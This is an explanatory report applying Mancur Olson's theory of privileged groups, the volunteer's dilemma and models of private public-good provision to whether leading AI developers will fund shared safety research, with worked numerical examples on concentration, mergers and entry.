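# Will the largest AI developers pay for safety research that everyone can use? Mancur Olson's privileged groups applied to AI

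## The question and the terms it uses

AI safety research is work on keeping AI systems from doing serious harm, whether by accident, through misuse or because people lose control of them. Universities, charities and governments pay for some of it, and so do the companies that build the most capable systems. Those companies publish part of what they find, even though a company that publishes a new safety method gives it to rivals who paid nothing and can spend the money they saved on overtaking it. Each company therefore has a reason to wait for the others to do the research. But the largest developers would also lose a great deal in a catastrophe, no matter whose system caused it, and a company with enough at stake might pay for the research even knowing that every rival will use it free. In 1965 the economist Mancur Olson described groups in which one member gains enough from a shared benefit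 to pay for all of it, and called them privileged. The question is whether the few companies at the front of AI development are a privileged group for safety research, or close to one.

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, argued that AI companies may want lower risks than competition lets any one of them choose. They named five conditions that help companies cooperate: trust, a large gain to share if all cooperate, a small loss for anyone who cooperates alone, a small gain for anyone who leaves the effort to others, and a large loss for everybody if nobody cooperates. A catastrophe would meet the last condition, but the outcome is doubtful because of how much a company can gain by leaving the effort to others.

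### Leading developers and catastrophe

The leading developers are the few companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of task, from writing software to answering questions about chemistry. At the end of 2026 they are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests and ranks models, puts Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first, with 65 points (*Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*). The next two are OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Neon, with 61 (*Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*, 2026). The main followers are Meta, Elon Musk's SpaceXAI and the Chinese companies behind the Kimi, DeepSeek and GLM models, the best of which trailed the leader by 12 points when Artificial Analysis (2026) compared them in October. Membership changes as companies enter, merge and fall behind.

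In this report, a catastrophe is an AI failure or misuse severe enough to destroy value across the whole industry and far beyond it. A model that helps someone make and release a dangerous pathogen could cause one. A chatbot inventing a refund policy is too minor to count, since it embarrasses one company and costs it some money. Developers already take the pathogen risk seriously. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) records that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices building biological weapons.

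Such an event would hurt developers that had nothing to do with it. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, compares it to Three Mile Island, the 1979 reactor accident in Pennsylvania, and expects an AI equivalent to damage the whole industry's reputation. Trout reasons that customers can judge an industry more easily than a single supplier, and that business customers find it very hard to tell how risky a given AI system is. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, go further and assume, in a model of two competing AI firms, that a disaster permanently ends the profits of both.

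This common danger gives a company only a limited incentive to protect the rest of the world, though, because the company can lose no more than it owns. It will consider the harm to everyone else only if courts, regulators or the consciences of its own people make it do so.

### Public goods and free riding

Economists call something a public good if one person's use leaves as much for others and it is hard to keep anyone from using it. A stable climate is the usual example. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, compare it with goods that fail one or both tests. An oil reserve fails both, since burned oil is gone and the owner can fence off the well. It is hard to keep people from fishing in the open ocean, but each catch leaves fewer fish for others. A satellite network can serve another subscriber with almost no loss to the rest, but its owner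 can refuse to connect anyone who does not pay. Economists call this a club good.

Free riding means enjoying a public good while leaving others to pay for it. A developer free rides when it downloads a rival's published test for dangerous capabilities, runs the test on its own model and spends nothing on designing tests. This is sensible for that developer, but Blomquist and colleagues point out that one company pays for safety work while everyone benefits, so when many companies reason this way, they spend less in total than would be best for them as a group.

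Research is especially exposed to the problem because so much of its cost comes at the start. Whoever explores a new idea pays for the dead ends as well as the method that works, while imitators pay only to copy that method. Trout therefore argues that exploratory safety research is close to a pure public good and that companies probably supply too little of it. The argument applies less well to the steady refinement of existing techniques, which makes up much of the safety work companies do. Trout also infers the shortfall from how research usually works in other fields and has not measured it.

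### What publication changes

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a way of training a model on people's judgements about which of its answers is better, passes both tests for a public good. Paul Christiano and colleagues published an influential version in 2017, as work on making AI systems do what people want. Any developer could read the paper, and one company's use of the method took nothing away from another's. Methods descended from it remain central to how companies train their models.

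Suppose the company that paid for the work had kept the method private. A hundred companies could still use it at once without using it up, but ninety-nine of them would not have access. The method would be a club good with the company as its only member. The knowledge is the same in both cases, and only access to it differs. Safety research is an unusual public good because a developer can withhold it, whereas no country can withhold a stable climate from its neighbours. A developer therefore decides first whether to pay for the research and then whether to share it.

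Blomquist and colleagues expect restrictions on safety knowledge to be temporary and the ideas to reach the rest of the field eventually. *On closed door AI safety research*, a LessWrong post, reports a former OpenAI employee's remark that breakthroughs tend to spread informally between companies, though its author doubts that they spread this way to developers in China. But even a temporary delay can matter. Artificial Analysis counted four new Google models in seven weeks in the autumn of 2026, so a method that stays secret for just six months may miss several generations of the systems it could have made safer. Meanwhile, other safety teams spend money rediscovering it.

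Shared safety research means methods, tools, findings or grants that lower the risk of a catastrophe and are open to every developer. Published training methods count, as does free software for inspecting what goes on inside a model. Money is not a public good, because two laboratories cannot spend the same dollar, so a research grant counts only if its results are made public. Findings shared only among members of an industry body do not fully count, because developers outside the body do not get them.

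Even when anyone can read a piece of safety research, applying it usually takes computing power and skilled staff, which are scarce. The research may also do more than improve safety. Human feedback training helped turn language models into profitable chatbots, and the profits paid for more powerful models. *On closed door AI safety research* treats the net effect on risk as disputed. A developer deciding whether to publish a method therefore has to consider what else its rivals will use it for.

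### In-house safety work and slowing down

This report needs to distinguish between kinds of investment in safety because companies' incentives differ for each, though people often speak of them as a single thing. Askell and colleagues, for example, group testing a system, researching its effects and delaying its release under responsible development. That grouping suits their question, which is whether companies will behave responsibly at all.

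In-house safety work is the work a company does on its own model, such as testing it before release, training it to refuse dangerous requests and guarding it against theft. The market rewards much of this. Customers dislike a model that makes things up, so a company that fixed the fault would win business, and Trout concludes that competition should produce plenty of effort against frequent, visible failures. Companies have less commercial reason to prevent rare catastrophes, because a slightly lower chance of one is hard to sell. Trout supports the charge of neglect with press reports of rushed tests, OpenAI's decision to disband the team it had assigned to controlling future superhuman systems, and a survey in which 70% of machine learning researchers wanted safety research to have higher priority. The charge is plausible but unproven, since the survey measures researchers' opinions rather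 than company spending, and a handful of news stories is thin evidence about a whole industry.

A company can also underspend on the safety of its own model when there is no other developer to free ride on. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models a supply chain in which one company provides the AI model and several competing firms build products on it. Competition generally drives the product firms to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's profit. The provider may spend less than the profit-maximising amount, because it does not collect the full value of the safety it creates.

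In-house work does protect outsiders. Askell and colleagues give the example of a faulty car brake, which endangers pedestrians as well as the driver. By the same logic, a model that refuses to help with a pathogen makes rival developers safer too. But rivals cannot apply that work to their own models. In-house work also changes the value of sharing. A published method lowers the risk only if other companies take on the expense of using it. Once a developer has made its own model fairly safe, most of the remaining danger to it comes from other people's models, so it has more reason to give the method away.

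Slowing AI development allows more time for knowledge to arrive but does not itself produce any. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, joined Elon Musk in saying that AI development needed to slow down, as reported in ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Their proposals depend on companies acting together and, to some extent, on governments, because a company that slows alone may lose its lead. There is also a fear inside the laboratories that even collaboration on safety could attract antitrust regulators, according to *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025). A company can publish a method without anyone else's agreement, so Olson's idea of a member who pays alone fits research better than it fits restraint.

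Fudenberg and Koh's model shows how the two connect. Write A for the capability of the most advanced system and X for the level of capability that current safety knowledge can handle. The danger depends on the gap,

D = A − X.

There is no risk of disaster while D is zero or less. Above zero, the risk persists and may grow as D increases. Slowing down holds back A, and shared safety research raises X if developers use it. In the model, X rises at a fixed speed that neither firm chooses or pays for. That is a reasonable simplification for a study of racing, but it leaves out the question of who pays for X. The model does suggest that faster safety progress would widen the range of conditions in which the firms voluntarily hold back, though it would not guarantee that they do. When Fudenberg and Koh made the risk rise linearly with D, they found that racing could persist at low enough levels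 of risk, even when safety advanced almost as fast as the firms could develop.

### What the evidence can show

In the same model, both firms race when the risk of disaster is low, either racing or restraint can last when it is moderate, and only restraint lasts when it is high. Theory can show which quantities matter, but not how large the risk from the next generation of AI models is. The answer also depends on assumptions, including that firms care only about profit. Askell and colleagues adopt that assumption as a kind of worst case but say they do not believe it, since the people who run and staff these companies care what their products do to the world.

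In laboratory experiments, researchers give volunteers real money, fix how much each gains from a common fund, and watch who pays in. They can raise one player's gain while keeping everything else the same, to test whether the player with the most at stake pays on behalf of the others. Observing AI companies could not isolate this effect. However, the results may not apply to those companies, because a student with twenty dollars is in a very different position from a board of directors facing a rival and a stock market listing.

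The records of companies and alliances concern the right kind of actor and real sums of money, but they show who paid for what and seldom why. A developer may publish a safety method to reduce the chance of a catastrophe, but the same paper can improve its reputation or please a researcher who might otherwise leave. The reasons for withholding research are also hard to establish. *On closed door AI safety research* draws on several accounts to conclude with confidence that the leading laboratories keep some safety findings to themselves. Its explanation of the motive is much more tentative: the reason may be commercial, or it may only be that writing up results takes time. Outsiders also cannot see how much work goes unpublished, so they can count what a developer has shared but do not know what fraction of its safety research that represents.

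## Olson's condition for one member to pay for everyone

Economists and political scientists once tended to assume that people who share an interest will act together to advance it. Olson (1965), in *The Logic of Collective Action*, argued that this does not follow, even when every member of a group is rational and they all agree on what the group needs. Firms in a competitive industry all want a high price for their product, but together they drive it down by raising output. A firm that held back alone would lose sales without noticeably raising the price. The same firms would all gain from a tariff on imports, but a firm that gives nothing to the lobbying campaign benefits from the tariff as much as one that pays. Even states, which can draw on patriotism and provide essential services, have to rely on taxes because voluntary gifts would not support them.

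Olson defined a collective, or public, good only by the difficulty of keeping it from other members of the group. The same thing can be collective for some people and private for others. Residents whose windows overlook a parade watch it free, while people in the stands need tickets. Safety research becomes a collective good for AI developers only when it is published, so the theory applies to a decision to pay for research and release it.

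Most of the book is about large groups, such as farm lobbies and trade unions. It discusses small groups, in which one member may gain enough to pay for everyone, mainly as a contrast, but they are the closer match for a handful of AI developers.

### When one member gains enough to pay

Suppose a project would bring a group a total gain of V and would cost C. A member's benefit share, F, is the fraction of V that goes to that member, so the member gains F × V. If it pays the whole cost itself, it has

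F × V − C

left over. It does better by paying than by going without whenever that amount is above zero, which means whenever

F > C / V.

The right-hand side is the project's cost as a fraction of its value to the whole group. If a project costs a tenth of that value, a member who gets more than a tenth of the benefit will pay for it. If it costs half, only a member who gets more than half the benefit will.

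In an invented example, four AI developers would together gain $1 billion from a safety research project that costs $350 million, and nobody can buy only part of it. C / V is therefore 35 percent. The developers would get 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent of the benefit.

| Developer | Benefit share | Gain from the project | Left over if it pays alone | Left over if the leader pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
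| Leader | 40% | $400 million | $50 million | $50 million |
| Runner-up | 30% | $300 million | −$50 million | $300 million |
| Third | 20% | $200 million | −$150 million | $200 million |
| Smallest | 10% | $100 million | −$250 million | $100 million |

The leader pays and comes out $50 million ahead, while the other three gain $600 million without spending anything. The leader needs no promise from its rivals. It may resent their free riding, but its only alternative is no project, which would leave it $50 million worse off.

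If the same $1 billion were divided equally among ten developers, each would gain $100 million from the project. A developer that paid the full $350 million cost would therefore lose $250 million overall, so none would pay for it alone. The total gain and cost are unchanged, so the ten would still be $650 million better off as a group if the project went ahead.

Real developers do not know V or F. Olson illustrated benefit shares with property owners who lobby for a tax rebate, where the tax assessor's records would show each owner's share. For a catastrophe, the nearest equivalent is probably a developer's share of the industry's total value, assuming the event would destroy the same fraction of every company. V is much harder to estimate because it depends on how much a piece of research lowers the chance of something that has never happened. Two developers with identical benefit shares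 could therefore disagree about whether the same project is worth paying for.

### Privileged, intermediate and latent groups

The four developers in the example form a privileged group, because the leader has reason to pay the full cost. Such a group may obtain the good without any organisation or agreement.

In an intermediate group, no member gains enough to pay alone, but there are few enough members that each would notice whether another was contributing. The ten equal developers are such a group. Four of them could split the $350 million cost, each paying $87.5 million for research worth $100 million to it. If one of the four dropped out, the research would be worth only $300 million to the remaining three combined, and they would cancel it. Each of the four therefore has a reason to pay, because the research depends on its contribution. But each would also prefer to be one of the six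 developers that get the research free. Olson thought such a group might or might not obtain the shared good, but could not do so without some coordination.

A latent group is one so large that no member notices what any other member does. If a thousand equal firms shared the $1 billion, each would gain $1 million, and more than 350 of them would have to split the cost before each contributor gained more than it paid. If one contributor left, the others would pay hardly any more. Olson concluded that such a group gets nothing unless it can compel its members to contribute or offer them a private reward for doing so, which he called a selective incentive. The American Medical Association, for example, attracted doctors with its journals and its help in malpractice suits, and gained political power as a by-product.

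These definitions depend on whether a contribution repays the member who makes it and whether other members notice it, and the number of members is only a rough guide to either. Four developers with equal shares would not be a privileged group for the $350 million project, because each would gain only $250 million. Ten developers would be a privileged group if the largest received 40 percent of the benefit, or $400 million. A free software tool that cost $5 million and was worth $1 billion to the industry would repay any developer that received more than half a percent of the benefit. The same companies can therefore be a privileged group for a cheap tool and an intermediate group for an expensive research programme. Whether members notice each other's contributions also depends on the information they have, and Olson allowed that an organisation could help by publicising who had paid.

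Olson believed that most industries had few enough firms to act for themselves. He wrote that the firms in an industry often formed a privileged group and seldom anything larger than an intermediate one, which would explain why business had so many more lobbies than workers or consumers did. As evidence he cited a count of 421 trade associations in metal products, 153 of which had fewer than 20 members. That count shows that small groups of firms organise, but an association with 15 dues-paying members is as likely to be intermediate as privileged. Olson also reported that in almost half of trade associations a handful of members bore nearly half the cost. This is closer to what the theory predicts, but many associations also sold members services such as credit checks and trade statistics, so the large firms were not paying only for the collective good.

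### How much research the payer buys

Most research does not come as a single project that a company must take or leave. A developer can hire ten more researchers or a hundred. For a good that comes in varying amounts, a member that pays alone keeps buying until its own gain from a little more equals the cost of a little more. If T is the amount, the stopping point is where

F × dV/dT = dC/dT.

Here dV/dT is the group's extra gain from one more unit, and dC/dT is that unit's cost. The industry optimum, the amount best for the group, is where the two are equal. Since F is less than one, the payer provides less than that.

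Suppose the same four developers can buy safety research in steps of $100 million, and each step is worth less than the one before.

| Step | Worth to all four | Worth to the leader (40%) | Worth to the runner-up (30%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $600 million | $240 million | $180 million |
| 2 | $300 million | $120 million | $90 million |
| 3 | $200 million | $80 million | $60 million |
| 4 | $120 million | $48 million | $36 million |
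| 5 | $80 million | $32 million | $24 million |

The leader buys two steps, because a third would cost it $100 million and return $80 million. Four steps would be best for the group, so stopping at two costs the developers $120 million in combined profit. The runner-up would have bought one step on its own, but it gets the leader's two for free and adds none. The total supply is therefore the amount that the member with the largest share wants for itself, regardless of how much the others want. Even a developer with 80 percent of the benefit would stop at three steps.

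The shortfall in this example counts only the developers' losses, because V leaves out everyone else a catastrophe would harm. The social optimum, meaning the amount that would be best for the world, is therefore probably higher than four steps. A privileged group can fund close to the amount that is best for its own members and still fund far too little for the public.

According to Olson, a group reaches its own optimum only if its members divide the cost of each additional unit in the same proportions as they divide the benefit. The leader would then pay $40 million towards the fourth step and gain $48 million, and the runner-up would pay $30 million and gain $36 million. All four developers would want the fourth step and none would want the fifth. Under any other division, some member's share of the cost exceeds its share of the benefit, and that member stops contributing before the group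 reaches its optimum. But the developers would have to agree on the division, and each would have a reason to understate how much it stood to gain.

### The small exploit the great

In the $350 million example, the leader bears all of the cost but receives only 40 percent of the gain. It is left with $50 million, while the smallest developer ends up with $100 million. Olson called this "exploitation" of the great by the small. He meant only a mismatch between what members gain and what they give up, and he admitted that the word had unfortunate moral overtones. He thought this mismatch might explain why large countries seemed to carry more than their share of NATO's costs, which he later studied with the economist Richard Zeckhauser.

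Olson doubted that the leader could get the others to help by threatening not to pay, because the largest member suffers most from having less of the good. But he gave too little weight to the money the leader would save. If the leader cancelled the $350 million project, it would be only $50 million worse off, whereas the runner-up would lose $300 million, so the leader could plausibly threaten to stop paying. Olson's other reason is stronger. A small member would never agree to pay much, so bargaining with it might not be worth the leader's effort. The smallest developer would contribute at most $100 million, and probably far less.

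Olson also conceded that the leader would rarely pay the whole cost in practice. A member that has already spent heavily on the good has less money left and values what remains more, while members that got the good free are richer and may want to buy some more of it. A later dictionary article, *Collective action* (Olson, 2008), gives a more hopeful account of very small groups. If an industry has only two large firms, each can see how its actions affect the other's profits, and they have a reason to keep bargaining until they reach the amount that is best for both. The article adds that they must have time to bargain, and AI developers may have little of it.

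### When several members could each pay

Suppose the price of the project falls from $350 million to $240 million. The leader would now gain $160 million after paying for it alone, and the runner-up would gain $60 million by doing the same. Having a second possible sponsor may not make the project safer, because each developer can now hope that the other will pay, and if both wait, the project won't happen. At $350 million, the leader did not have this reason to wait because it knew that nobody else would pay.

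Olson noted in a footnote that members might all hold back in the mistaken belief that someone else would pay, but he thought it unlikely that they would all go on making this mistake permanently. Diekmann (1985) treated the situation as a problem in its own right in *Volunteer's Dilemma*. One volunteer is enough to provide the good, but each member prefers that someone else volunteer, and everyone loses if nobody does. A member should therefore pay if it expects nobody else to, and wait otherwise.

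The game has two stable outcomes in which one developer pays and the other does not. In a third, each decides at random, with odds that leave the other indifferent between paying and waiting. The leader gains $160 million if it pays and $400 million if it waits and the runner-up pays, so it is indifferent when the runner-up pays with a probability of 40 percent. The runner-up gains $60 million if it pays and $300 million if it waits and the leader pays, so it is indifferent when the leader pays with a probability of 20 percent. Both then wait 48 percent of the time, and the project goes unfunded even though either developer could have profited by paying for it alone.

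Oddly, the developer with more at stake is the one more likely to wait. Diekmann (1993), in *Cooperation in an Asymmetric Volunteer's Dilemma Game*, derived this result for players with unequal stakes or costs, and named the members of Olson's privileged group as a case to which the game applies. Adding potential volunteers makes matters worse when all of them are alike. If each of N members gains U and volunteering costs K, the probability that any one of them waits is

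q = (K / U)^(1/(N − 1)).

When the gain is twice the cost, two members each wait half the time, and nobody provides the good in 25 percent of cases. With five members, each waits 84 percent of the time, and nobody provides the good in 42 percent of cases.

People do not seem to behave quite like this. Diekmann put the choice to students at the University of Mannheim, who could earn about ten German marks, and analysed the answers of the 301 who had understood the game. In one pairing, volunteering cost the strong player 20 points and the weak player 80, for a benefit of 100 to each. Under the random strategy, 80 percent of strong players and 20 percent of weak players would wait. Instead, 16 percent of the strong players and 93 percent of the weak players waited. Most players apparently treated the strong player as the obvious volunteer because volunteering cost that player less, as the economist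 Thomas Schelling's theory of unspoken coordination would predict.

That is encouraging for an industry with one clear leader, but the effect was much less clear in groups of five. There, volunteering cost the strong player 40 points and each of the others 50, and 70 percent of strong players waited, almost the same as the 72 percent in groups where everyone's costs were equal. In pairs with the same 40- and 50-point costs, only 33 percent of strong players waited, so the larger group seems to have made them less willing to volunteer. In *Yes, I'll do it*, Kopányi-Peuker (2018) tested groups of three to about 100 people and likewise found that their choices did not fit the random strategy, and that willingness to volunteer did not simply fall as the groups grew.

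The danger of waiting is greatest for projects that a company must fund in full or not at all. When research comes in steps, as in the earlier table, only the leader wants a second step. If the runner-up bought the first, the leader would add one more, and the runner-up would regret paying. The runner-up therefore has good reason to leave both steps to the leader, and the leader has little hope that anyone else will pay. Two developers of nearly equal size can't be as sure which of them should go first. They can at least watch each other and step in later, unlike the students, who made a single choice. But if both hold back for a year to see whether the other will fund a project, the industry goes without the research for that year.

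### Inclusive and exclusive goods

Olson also distinguished between exclusive and inclusive collective goods. The benefit of an exclusive collective good is limited, so members compete for shares of it. His example was the high price that every firm in an industry wants. Customers will buy only so much at any given price, so each sale by one firm leaves less for the others, and each firm wants as few other firms in the group as possible. An inclusive collective good keeps all or most of its value when more people enjoy it, so a group seeking one usually welcomes new members who might share the cost. A tariff campaign is inclusive in this sense because another firm's support reduces what the rest must contribute.

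The condition for acting alone is similar in both cases. A firm that cuts its output to hold up the price gives up sales, and it collects only its own share of the industry's gain from the higher price. If a 1 percent cut in the industry's output raises the price by 4 percent, a firm with a quarter of the sales has just enough reason to stop expanding. In an industry of a thousand equal firms, the same cut would have to raise the price by 1,000 percent before any of them held back.

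The goods differ most in how much damage a firm does by not taking part. A firm that stays out of a tariff campaign takes nothing from the firms that pay for it. A firm that ignores an agreement to restrict output can expand and take the customers that the others turned away, unless its costs rise steeply as it grows. Such agreements therefore tend to need every firm to take part, so any firm can hold out for a better deal.

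Olson stressed that whether a good is inclusive or exclusive depends on the goal, not the group, because the same firms may pursue both kinds at once. Trade unions, for example, appeal to the solidarity of all workers but also limit the number of apprentices who may enter a trade. AI developers also pursue both kinds of good. Protection from a catastrophe is inclusive, since one developer's safety does not reduce another's, but customers and a technical lead are exclusive. A newcomer could therefore contribute to safety research but would also be another rival. An agreement to slow down has features of both kinds of good, because it would make every developer safer, but any that refused to join could overtake the rest.

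The condition F > C / V assumes that safety research is purely inclusive. If a published method also helps rivals win customers, the leader has to subtract its lost profits from its gain. In the $350 million example, a loss of just over $50 million would stop it from paying.

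## How concentration and new entrants change the amount supplied

When the four developers bought safety research in steps, the amount they got depended entirely on the developer with the largest share of the benefit. Mergers, breakups and new companies change those shares, so they may also change how much research the industry gets. Working out the effect requires considering all the developers' choices together, because one may spend less when it sees another spend more.

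*On the private provision of public goods* (Bergstrom, Blume and Varian, 1986) sets out the model that much of the later work starts from. Each member of a group divides a fixed income between its own uses and a gift to the public good, and the amount of the good is the sum of the gifts. Each member chooses the gift that suits it best, treating the others' gifts as fixed, and the group is in equilibrium when no member would want to change its gift. Under weak assumptions there is exactly one equilibrium.

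### Moving money between contributors

Suppose two developers have budgets of $50 million and $40 million. Each gives to shared safety research until total spending on that research equals the money it has left for its own projects. In equilibrium, the first gives $20 million, the second gives $10 million, and each keeps $30 million. If $5 million of the first developer's budget moves to the second, the first cuts its gift to $15 million and the second raises its gift to $15 million. The industry still gets $30 million of research, and each developer still keeps $30 million.

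As expected, the developer that lost money gives less and the one that gained money gives more. More surprisingly, Faias, Moreno-García and Myles (2020), in *Bergstrom, Blume, and Varian*, point out that the two changes cancel exactly for a very wide range of preferences. Cornes and Hartley (2003), in *Aggregative Public Good Games*, explain this using full income, which is a member's own income plus everything the others give. The first developer's full income is $60 million both before the transfer ($50 million plus $10 million) and after it ($45 million plus $15 million), so the developer wants the same total as before. The second developer's full income does not change either.

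*On the Private Provision of Public Goods* (Ley, 1996) limits this result to cases where no contributor loses more than it was originally giving. The first developer gave $20 million, so it can lose up to that much without changing the total. If it loses $25 million to the second developer, it has only $25 million left and gives nothing. The second developer now has $65 million and spends half of it on research, so the total rises to $32.5 million. Shifting more of the money to one developer increases the supply only after the other has stopped contributing.

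Transferring money from non-contributing members to a contributor can also raise the total. Faias and colleagues describe a group with one contributor and two members that contribute nothing. If each of the two gives the contributor a dollar, the contributor spends part of the two dollars on the public good. If that extra spending is worth more than a dollar to each of the two givers, all three are better off.

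The cancelling also requires that a dollar buys the same amount of the good no matter who spends it. Cornes and Hartley found that if one contributor works more cheaply, moving money to it raises the total and leaves every contributor better off. In their example, two members start with equal incomes and equal costs. If one member's costs double, it ends up better off because it stops contributing and leaves the job to the other. Similarly, if one developer has an unusually efficient safety team, its rivals could leave more of the research to it.

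None of this shows that mergers are harmless, because the theorem concerns transfers of money and a merger changes who receives the benefit. A company that cares only about profit and can borrow freely would not change its research spending after a cash transfer. It buys research until the last dollar spent brings back a dollar, and that return depends on its share of the benefit rather than on how much cash it has.

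### The largest share

Suppose research costing G dollars is worth $10 billion times the natural logarithm of G to the whole industry. With a logarithm, every doubling of research is worth the same amount, here about $6.9 billion, whether the total goes from $1 billion to $2 billion or from $4 billion to $8 billion. One more dollar of research is worth $10 billion / G to the industry. A firm with benefit share F that pays alone stops where F × $10 billion / G equals one dollar, which gives

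G = F × $10 billion.

A leader that receives 40 percent of the benefit spends $4 billion on safety research. At that point, another dollar of research would return 75 cents to a firm with a 30 percent share and 25 cents to a firm with a 10 percent share, so neither adds anything. The best total for the industry is $10 billion, the amount a single firm would choose if it received the whole benefit.

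If the firms with 40 and 30 percent merge, the new firm has 70 percent and spends $7 billion on research. Before the merger, the industry lost about $3.2 billion in combined profit by spending less than its optimum. Afterward, it loses about $0.6 billion. Most of the improvement goes to firms outside the merger. The merging firms gain about $0.9 billion after paying for the extra $3 billion of research, while the remaining 30 percent of the industry gains about $1.7 billion without paying for any of the increase. Safer AI would therefore be a weak reason for two developers to merge, even when the merger greatly increased the research.

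Ten equal firms would supply $1 billion between them. The model determines only the total, so one firm might pay all of it or each might pay $100 million. Together, the firms would be about $14 billion worse off than at the industry optimum, although the technology and the danger have not changed.

Antitrust authorities commonly measure concentration by squaring each firm's percentage share and adding up the results. The index is 10,000 for a monopoly and close to zero for an industry of many small firms. In this example, it is a poor predictor of how much research the firms supply.

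| Benefit shares (percent) | Sum of squared shares | Research supplied |
|---|---|---|
| 70, 20, 10 | 5,400 | $7 billion |
| 40, 40, 20 | 3,600 | $4 billion |
| 40, 30, 20, 10 | 3,000 | $4 billion |
| 40, 20, 20, 20 | 2,800 | $4 billion |
| 45, 15, 15, 15, 10 | 2,800 | $4.5 billion |
| Ten firms with 10 each | 1,000 | $1 billion |

The amount of research supplied here depends on the largest firm's share. If two of the 20 percent firms merged in the industry with shares of 40, 20, 20 and 20, the index would rise by 800 points but the supply would stay at $4 billion. The industry with a 45 percent leader has the same index as that industry before the merger, yet it gets $500 million more research. A merger of followers adds research only if it creates a firm bigger than the leader. Merging the two 20 percent firms may even do some harm, because it would leave two 40 percent firms that could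 each hope the other will pay.

When firms' costs differ, the firm that pays is the one with the highest benefit share divided by cost. If the runner-up, with a 30 percent share, could do for 60 cents the research that costs the leader a dollar, it would pay instead of the leader. It would keep funding research until the industry had as much as $5 billion would buy from the leader.

### What an entrant takes and what it adds

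A new company can reduce the research supplied, leave it unchanged or increase it, depending on where its business comes from. A firm's stake is its share of the benefit multiplied by the industry's $10 billion. A leader with a 40 percent share has a stake of $4 billion and spends that amount. The table starts with firms holding shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent.

| What happens | Largest share | Research supplied | Industry optimum |
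|---|---|---|---|
| No entry | 40% | $4 billion | $10 billion |
| An entrant takes 5 points from the leader | 35% | $3.5 billion | $10 billion |
| An entrant takes 5 points from the runner-up | 40% | $4 billion | $10 billion |
| An entrant finds new customers and adds a stake of $2.5 billion | 32% | $4 billion | $12.5 billion |
| An entrant finds new customers and adds a stake of $6 billion | 37.5% | $6 billion | $16 billion |

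An entrant that wins customers from the leader weakens the only firm that pays for shared safety research, but winning them from a follower doesn't change the amount supplied because the follower wasn't contributing.

When the entrant brings in new customers, a developer's share of the industry becomes a misleading guide to how much research it will fund. With $2.5 billion of new business, the leader's share falls from 40 to 32 percent, but it has lost no business and has as much reason to pay as before. Research stays at $4 billion. The gap between that amount and the industry optimum still grows, because the industry now has more to protect. In the last case, the entrant has the largest stake, so it takes over the whole cost and the old leader stops paying. The entrant's 37.5 percent share is smaller than the 40 percent the old leader started with, but it funds 50 percent more research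 than the old leader did.

Entry can also reduce what a firm has at stake, even if the firm keeps all its customers. If a newcomer started a price war that halved the value of every company, a leader that kept its 40 percent share would spend $2 billion instead of $4 billion. The example also leaves out how entry might affect how hard developers race for a lead.

### When division makes no difference

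The logarithmic example assumes that a firm can buy as much research as it likes at the same price. Suppose instead that each firm's costs rise as it does more. Let each unit of research be worth a constant amount v to the industry, and let a firm that contributes g units pay

g² / 2.

One more unit then costs the firm about g, so it stops where g equals its own gain from a unit:

g = F × v.

The firms' shares of the benefit add up to one, so their contributions add up to v however the industry is divided. If a unit is worth $10 million and costs are in millions of dollars, firms with 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent of the benefit contribute 4, 3, 2 and 1 units, for a total of ten. Ten equal firms contribute one unit each, and a monopoly contributes all ten.

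Unlike in the logarithmic example, every firm contributes, because each firm's first units cost almost nothing. The ten small firms also do the work for much less, paying $500,000 each, or $5 million together, while a monopoly pays $50 million for its ten units.

Fragmentation still leaves the industry further from its optimum. To maximise their combined profit, the firms would each have to contribute until another unit cost $10 million, its full value to the industry. That means ten units from every firm, or 40 units from four firms and 100 from ten. The industry supplies 10 units in either case, which is a quarter of the optimum with four firms and a tenth with ten.

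Squared costs are the dividing line between two opposite results. More generally, let a firm's cost for one more unit be g raised to the power a. With N equal firms, the total is

G = N × (v / N)^(1/a).

When a is one, meaning costs are squared, N cancels out. Splitting the industry reduces the total if costs rise more slowly than that (a below one) and increases it if they rise more steeply (a above one).

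### The dispute over group size

Olson made two claims about large groups. The first was that the larger a group is, the further it falls short of its own optimum. Pecorino (2015), in the review *Olson's Logic of Collective Action at fifty*, called this the weak version. The second, stronger claim was that a larger group provides less of the good in absolute terms. The quadratic example fits the first claim but contradicts the second.

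Chamberlin (1974), in *Provision of Collective Goods As a Function of Group Size*, disputed Olson's claim that larger groups supply less in total. When others give, a member is better off and can afford more of everything, so it usually cuts its own gift by less than a dollar for each dollar they give. Because of this income effect, new members add more than existing members cut. For an exclusive good, newcomers also use up part of the benefit, and this congestion tends to lower the total. Chamberlin concluded that the total rises with group size for inclusive goods and falls for exclusive ones.

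With the preferences described earlier, each developer gives until total research spending equals the money it has left. One developer with $60 million gives $30 million. If a second joins with its own $60 million, each gives $20 million, for a total of $40 million. Ten such developers give about $5.5 million each, or $54.5 million together, and the total never passes $60 million however many join. If a single budget of $60 million is instead divided equally among ten developers, they give only about $5.5 million in total. Adding members that bring their own money increases the supply, while splitting the same money among more members reduces it, and much of the disagreement comes from treating these as one question.

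McGuire (1974), in *Group Size, Group Homogeneity, and the Aggregate Provision of a Pure Public Good*, reached the same conclusion as Chamberlin about pure public goods. Okuguchi (1984), in *Utility function, group size, and the aggregate provision of a pure public good*, extended it to groups whose members have different preferences. According to Chamberlin, Olson had assumed there was no income effect, so each member cut its contribution by a full dollar for every dollar others gave. That assumption fits a rich company with easy access to credit better than a start-up with a fixed budget. But even under that assumption, the supply does not fall as Olson predicted. In the logarithmic example, if an eleventh firm with its own $1 billion stake joined ten equal firms, the supply would stay at $1 billion.

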